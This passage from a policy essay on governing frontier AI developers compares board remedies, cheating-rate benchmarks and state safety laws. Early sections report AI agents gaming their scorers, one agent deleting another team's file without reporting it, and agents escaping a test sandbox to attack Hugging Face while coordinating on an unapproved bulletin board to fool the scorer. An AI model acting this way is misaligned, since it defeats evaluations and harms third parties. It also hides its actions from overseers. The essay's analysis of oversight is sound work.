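Serious accidents are also too rare for their counts to show whether better governance makes companies safer. If a well-governed developer had a 1% chance of one each year and a badly governed developer had a 2% chance, detecting the difference reliably would take about 2,300 company-years of data on each kind, or 4,600 in total. Five developers would take more than 900 years to produce that much data.

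Researchers can get more data by testing models instead of waiting for accidents. In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one agent that had to free some storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The results include:

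| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Rates differ so much between models from the same company that any effect of the board is hard to detect. Google's models differ by almost 55 percentage points, even though the same founders control Alphabet and the same people run Google DeepMind whichever model one tests. Google looks worse than xAI if judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and far better if judged by Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's rate also fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between one model and a newer one. Differences this large within a company must come mostly from how engineers trained each model.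 The rates are therefore weak evidence that Elon Musk's control of xAI explains Grok's high rate, or that OpenAI's safety committee explains its low one.

The estimates for single models are imprecise too. Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. Rankings also change with the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions that outsiders hide in the material an agent reads.

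Gray Swan also has a connection to one of the companies it ranks. Kolter, its co-founder and chief technical adviser, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private tests to AI developers. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores, but Kolter's two roles would still be a problem for any study that used the scores to judge OpenAI's board.

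Two safety tests ranked OpenAI and Anthropic in opposite orders. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how often five models tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, using an automated monitor that may miss some cases. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the results, three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of tests in July, and two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%. On Gray Swan's newer test, OpenAI's best models did better than Anthropic's. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differed, but a study of governance would reach opposite conclusions depending on which it used. According to AISI, cheating depends heavily on training methods, including alignment training, and not only on a model's capability.

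A low score also doesn't mean that a company is handling its models safely. Faisal reports that in July OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated also exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. Four months later, an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. Judging the board would also require knowing what the directors heard about the escape, when they heard it and what they asked for in response. The Blue Bell and Boeing lawsuits brought out this kind of evidence.

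### Which earlier findings should carry over

Without direct tests, the best way to judge whether a finding from ordinary companies applies to safety is to ask whether it depends on the pursuit of profit. If it depends only on how directors spend their time or respond to a powerful person, it should apply.

| Finding in ordinary companies | How well it should carry over to safety | Why |
|---|---|---|
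| Distracted directors miss more meetings | Well | Hours spent elsewhere are lost to every subject on the agenda |
| Busy or co-opted boards dismiss chief executives less readily for poor results | Well, with one reservation | Directors who avoid a confrontation over profit will probably avoid one over a release |
| Accounts are less reliable when directors are distracted | Fairly well | A safety committee also has to check what managers report |
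| Results vary more under founders | Uncertain | Nobody knows whether a founder's caution varies as much as the share price |
| Distraction lowers profit and company value | Poorly | Neither figure includes most of the harm to outsiders |

The studies of dismissals measured how boards respond to poor financial results. A board may act quickly when profit falls and still overlook a near miss that cost nothing. Boeing's directors removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, fourteen months after the first 737 MAX crash and nine months after regulators grounded the plane. By then the crisis was already very expensive. So a board's record of dismissing chief executives for poor results is good evidence that it is willing to confront them, but weaker evidence that it would do so over safety.

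The higher profits linked to better oversight could even come at the expense of safety. If attentive directors notice that six weeks of extra testing will cost the company $500 million in sales, and press the chief executive to skip it, their company will report a higher return on assets than one whose directors were too busy to notice.

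## Which remedies fit the evidence?

Each of the usual remedies addresses some of the four problems and leaves the others alone:

| Remedy | Lack of time | Conflicting interests | Power | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on board seats | Partly | No | No | No |
| Time and exclusivity terms for executives | Yes | Only if they also restrict investments | No | No |
| Key-person clause | Yes | No | No | Partly |
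| Deputies and succession plans | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Protected head of safety | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Staff for the overseers | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Time limits on super-voting shares | No | No | Yes | No |

### Limits on board seats

American law sets no general limit on how many boards a director may join. Pressure to limit board seats comes from large fund managers and from proxy advisers, which recommend that investors vote against directors who hold too many. The law firm Weil lists the current limits of the two main advisers in *ISS Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026) and *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026). Cooley's *Key Updates in BlackRock’s and Vanguard’s 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026) gives Vanguard's limits.

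| | Executives of listed companies | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | Chief executives: three boards, including their own | Five boards |
| Glass Lewis | One board besides their own, or two for an executive chair | Five boards |
| Vanguard | Two boards in total | Four boards |

BlackRock, the largest fund manager, used to accept chief executives serving on two outside boards. In 2019 it began enforcing a limit of one and voted against 94 chief executives, up from 32 the year before, according to Insurance Journal's *Serving on One Outside Board Is Enough, BlackRock Warns Directors* (2019). Its vice chairman, Barbara Novick, explained that several boards sound manageable until something goes wrong at one of the companies, which is the same reasoning as in the studies of attention shocks.

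Directors do seem to be taking on less. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post on chief executives' outside board seats reports that the share of S&P 500 chief executives who hold them fell from 52% to 37% over a decade. *2025 U.S. Governance Post-Season Review* (Mayberry, 2025) also found fewer directors with heavy outside commitments, and more investor support for those who remained. Enforcement is becoming more flexible. Vanguard now says that it "may" vote against overcommitted directors, where it used to say "will". ISS's *Proposed Benchmark Policy Changes for 2026* reports that investors strongly preferred stricter limits, but ISS left its own unchanged because companies wanted flexibility and standards differ between countries. BlackRock opposed directors for overcommitment at 491 companies in the year to June 2026, about 4% of the companies where it voted (*2026 Global Voting Spotlight*, 2026).

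The best evidence for limits on board seats is Hauser's finding that companies do better when a merger abolishes one of a director's other boards. But such limits wouldn't address the distraction that Stein and Zhao measured, which came from directors' main jobs. The directors they studied held only 2.2 board seats on average, so most were presumably within today's limits. If a director spends 3,000 hours a year running another company and 228 on a second outside board, giving up that board seat would reduce the director's other commitments by only 7%.

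The limits also miss most of the arrangements that matter at AI developers. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, would pass all of them if he held no other seats. Elon Musk passes too, because only two of his companies, SpaceX and Tesla, are listed. Even if he exceeded the limit, Glass Lewis would not recommend voting against him at a company where he is an executive. Its rule is meant to protect the other companies on whose boards an executive sits, on the assumption that the executive's own company comes first. Seats on OpenAI's board don't count until the company lists, and seats on Anthropic's trust don't count either.

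A stricter rule could bar anyone with a full-time job elsewhere from a developer's safety committee. Committee members would then have far more time, but the pool of candidates would shrink. Stein and Zhao cite a survey in which about a third of the new independent directors at S&P 500 companies in 2018 were active top executives elsewhere. They also cite evidence that investors welcome such appointments, although perhaps only the first one on each board. A developer might reasonably accept one busy chief executive for advice on running a large company, and reserve most seats on the safety committee for people who can clear a week at short notice.

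### Time and exclusivity terms

Contracts for hired chief executives often require them to work full time for the company and to ask the board before taking outside posts. Musk has no such terms with SpaceX or Tesla. Little direct evidence shows that these terms improve a company's results. In the golf study, boards seemed able to discipline mainly new chief executives, so a board that wants such terms should probably get them before the chief executive starts.

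An annual minimum of working hours is a poor fit for safety decisions, because a chief executive could work 2,500 hours a year for an AI developer and still be away in the week when a test result needs attention. A more useful rule would require the chief executive to be available within a day during the two weeks before a major release, and to hand over the running of any other company for that period.

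Exclusivity terms usually restrict outside work but rarely limit ownership, so an executive can comply with one while owning a third of a supplier. A board could require the executive to sell such stakes. This would remove a conflict more completely than recusal can, but selling a stake as large as Sam Altman's in Helion, an unlisted company, could take years and lower its price. A blind trust, whose manager doesn't tell the owner what it holds, would achieve little, because Altman would know that it held Helion until he heard of a sale. A chief executive with a portfolio like his might turn down a job that required him to sell. A more realistic term would forbid new investments in the developer's suppliers and customers, and require the executive to sell existing ones as opportunities arise.

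### A key-person clause for safety decisions

Investors in a private equity or venture capital fund commit their money for years and choose the fund largely for the people who run it, so their agreement often names those people. If a named manager dies, leaves or stops giving the fund the agreed time, the fund must suspend new investments. It can usually still complete deals it has signed and look after the companies it owns. The investors then accept a replacement or end new investment for good.

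This design is useful because the suspension is automatic and the managers have to persuade the investors to lift it. The investors don't have to notice a problem in time and win an argument about it. Part-time overseers of an AI developer are in the opposite position today, since a release normally goes ahead unless they find out about it and object. These clauses are common, but their effects haven't been tested, because fund agreements are mostly private and researchers can't easily compare funds with and without them.

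For an AI developer, releasing a new model would take the place of making a new investment, and existing services would continue. A clause might read:

> The chief executive and the head of safety are the Responsible Persons. Each has a deputy approved by the board's safety committee. In the 14 days before the company releases a new frontier model or starts to use one extensively in-house, each Responsible Person must spend at least ten hours examining its test results, and must question the testers without the product team present. If a Responsible Person cannot complete this review, the deputy takes over that person's part in the decision, and only the safety committee may then reverse the deputy's refusal. If neither of them can complete the review, the company must postpone the release or internal use until the committee approves a replacement who has completed it. Existing services continue,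 and the company may always withdraw a model or make it safer. The committee's secretary, who does not report to the chief executive, records compliance. The company publishes each postponement, with the reason, within 30 days. Only the safety committee may waive this clause, in writing and before the release.

Under these terms, a chief executive who had spent the week at another company could not approve a model's release after a five-minute call, so either the deputy would decide or the company would delay the release.

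The ten hours are a guess, and a chief executive could spend them without learning anything. The private meeting with the testers is harder to fake, and it gives them a chance to mention what the summary left out. The clause also doesn't address motives, so a chief executive with a stake in the outcome could satisfy it by studying the results closely and still decide badly.

Under the fund version, all releases would stop whenever the chief executive left. A threat to resign would then become even more powerful, and directors would have another reason to give way. Approved deputies avoid this problem by allowing the developer to carry on without either of the people it has named.

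The hardest question is who would enforce the clause. A fund's investors can enforce theirs because they control the money that the managers want to invest. Anthropic's trust could press the directors it elects to adopt and apply such a clause, and OpenAI's foundation could do the same. At SpaceX, Musk could refuse the clause or have his directors remove it later. A government buying AI services or a lender financing data centres could make the clause a condition of its contract, which a founder could not change alone.

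### Deputies, successors and a second expert

The studies of illness and death give good support for spreading authority before an emergency, since the harm was greatest where power was concentrated or the founding team was small. They did not test succession plans, but they suggest that a company suffers less if others can already do the work.

A written plan should name an emergency successor and candidates for the permanent job. The New York Stock Exchange requires its companies' governance guidelines to cover emergency succession, but Nasdaq, where SpaceX, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta trade, has no equivalent rule. Naming a successor is not enough, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023 when their interim chief executive joined the effort to bring Altman back. It would be better to rehearse the handover, for example by having the deputy make a real release decision twice a year while the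 chief executive is on holiday.

Rehearsals would also show directors how much the company depends on its leader. In the earlier example of the $400 billion developer, directors would give way unless the chance of an accident was above 24%. If a prepared successor halved the expected loss from a resignation, that threshold would fall to 12%. A chief executive may resist for this reason, or because naming a successor starts a contest among senior staff.

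Safety committees also need a backup for technical knowledge. At the rate Masulis and Zhang found, an independent director who is a committee's only technical expert will be preoccupied in 21.9% of years. Two such experts would both be preoccupied in only 4.8% of years (0.219²) if their distractions were unrelated, or about 11.6% if a shared event such as a stock-market listing distracts everyone in one year in ten, as in the earlier example. Even the higher figure is roughly half the original risk, so appointing a second expert looks like one of the cheapest improvements available. However, it is difficult to find one who has no job at a competitor and no shares in the developer.

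### A protected head of safety, and staff for the overseers

Banks that lost less in the financial crisis tended to have a high-ranking risk officer who worked with an active board committee. European Union law also forbids a bank to remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the board members who supervise its executives. An AI developer could adopt both arrangements. Its head of safety would report to the safety committee as well as the chief executive, and would meet the committee regularly without other executives present. Dismissing the head of safety would require the committee's approval.

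Protection from dismissal alone is easy to get around. A chief executive who can't fire the head of safety can still cut the team's computing power, freeze the head's pay or schedule meetings without them. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team computing power, but the team struggled to get it, according to Jan Leike. So the committee should also approve the safety budget and the head's pay. The opposite risk is that a protected head of safety does the job badly and is hard to remove, or grows so cautious that colleagues stop consulting them. A fixed term of perhaps four years would limit that damage.

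The overseers also need their own staff. If a thorough independent review of one model's test results takes 200 hours, two analysts who each work 1,800 hours a year could do 18 reviews a year. Anthropic's pace in 2026 was about eight models a year. Two salaries are a trivial expense for a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual commitments. The analysts could attend test meetings, warn the committee when a release was close and tell it which questions to ask. They would need to answer to the committee and hold no shares, or they would have the same incentives as the staff they were checking.

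*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to SpaceX from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large American investors, suggests another easy change. Where one person is both chief executive and chair, the council wants an independent director to approve the board's agendas, its meeting schedules and the information it receives. Blue Bell's directors might have heard about the listeria years earlier if someone other than the executives had decided what information reached them. Anthropic's board could adopt the same arrangement, since its chair is also the company's president.

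### Time limits on super-voting shares

A time limit, or sunset, turns a founder's ten-vote shares into ordinary ones after a set period. ISS generally recommends voting against the entire board of a company with unequal voting rights, except new nominees, but Weil notes an exception for newly listed companies whose unequal rights expire within seven years. Glass Lewis also considers seven years reasonable. On June 9, 2026, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose member funds manage about $5.2 trillion, asked SpaceX to add a sunset because the company's June 3 filing had none. Under that filing, Musk's special shares would convert only if he transferred them.

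A sunset clause that ends founders' extra voting rights seven years after listing fits the evidence on company value fairly well. The premium that investors pay for young dual-class companies tends to disappear six to nine years after listing. That pattern shows when founders' control stops looking valuable, but it doesn't prove that ending their control would help. Companies that agree to a sunset may also differ in other ways from those that refuse, so comparing the two groups may not show the sunset's effect.

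Seven years looks far too long for safety. A developer that kept up Anthropic's 2026 pace would release more than fifty models before the limit took effect, and any of them could cause a disaster. A limit tied to events could take effect sooner, for example by ending the extra votes if the founder took a full-time post elsewhere or if their stake fell below 10%. The second condition also addresses the weak incentives of founders who keep control after selling most of their shares.

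A sunset on a founder's control also hands power to shareholders, who may be less patient than the founder. Glass Lewis may recommend voting against directors after an AI-related incident, but only if poor oversight caused material harm to shareholders. That policy might not cover a developer whose model harmed only outsiders. If a founder has used their control to delay risky models, ordinary shareholders might end the delays. Sunsets therefore make more sense when the votes pass to a body with a safety mission, such as a foundation or trust, rather than to ordinary shareholders.

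### What the law requires inside a developer

Three sets of rules cover how frontier AI developers organise responsibility for safety. The EU has a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with its AI Act. California's SB 53 is already in force, and its text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

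| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for safety | Separate people manage, monitor, check and oversee risk | The developer describes its own governance practices | The developer describes its own governance practices |
| What directors must receive | A board committee or other independent body oversees risk | Safety staff's anonymous warnings, at least once a quarter | No equivalent |
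| Minimum time for leaders | None | None | None |
| Conflicts of interest | The executive who monitors risk does not run products | Officers or directors accused in a warning need not receive it | The developer discloses its owners |
| Succession | None | None | None |

The European code is the most specific. It also commits developers to giving the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, which is closer to a rule about time than anything in the American laws. But Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

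New York considered a firmer rule in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to the National Law Review. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that text, and Davis Polk's summary of it mentions only governance practices. Naming one person is a modest step, but regulators would know whom to question and could more easily notice when the job was empty.

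SB 53 does more than the table suggests, because it makes large developers follow their own published frameworks. The statute defines a framework as "technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. A key-person clause or a rule protecting the head of safety would seem to fit that definition. If a developer included either provision in its framework and then ignored it, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations. Neither sum would deter a company worth hundreds of billions, but a public lawsuit might. The developer could still delete the provision, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

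This also gives developers an incentive to promise little. Lawyers may advise against putting firm commitments in the framework, because a developer that makes fewer commitments has fewer to violate. A law could avoid the problem by requiring every large developer to include certain commitments, such as naming a deputy for release decisions.

California also bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee proves that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. This gives a head of safety in California some of the protection described above, but it probably wouldn't help if the chief executive fired them over an ordinary disagreement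 about how much testing a model needed. The RAISE Act has no such protections.

New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to fill some of the gaps without a new law. Large developers must file a statement with the department identifying their current and recent owners, and the department can ask for more information. It could presumably ask which other companies a developer's leaders run or partly own, and who decides on a release when they are away. The answers might not change any decision, but they would give outsiders facts that they now have to piece together from lawsuits and prospectuses.

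### More people with a veto

Many of these remedies let more people stop a release, which also makes it more likely that a safe model is blocked. Suppose four people can each stop a release, and each catches a real danger half the time and wrongly blocks 2% of safe models. If their judgments are independent, together they catch 94% of dangers (1 − 0.5⁴) but block about 8% of safe models (1 − 0.98⁴). Blocking a safe model could cause a company in a close race to lose customers to a less careful rival, and could delay a model that fixes its predecessor's faults.

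Shared responsibility can also make each person less careful. If all four assume that someone else has read the results, and each therefore catches only 15% of dangers, the group catches 48%, slightly less than one careful person working alone. A developer can reduce this risk by making one named person responsible for each model's tests and having the others record their own views before hearing anyone else's. Speed matters most when a released model turns out to be dangerous, so one person should be able to withdraw a model, even if several must approve its release.

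A founder who controls the company can refuse nearly all of these remedies. Investors have the most influence before they invest, but even that may not be enough. SpaceX listed in the same month that it received the council's letter, with Musk still in control. OpenAI has not listed yet, so its future shareholders could still ask for a protected head of safety or a rehearsed succession. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could ask for the same when OpenAI notifies them of governance changes.
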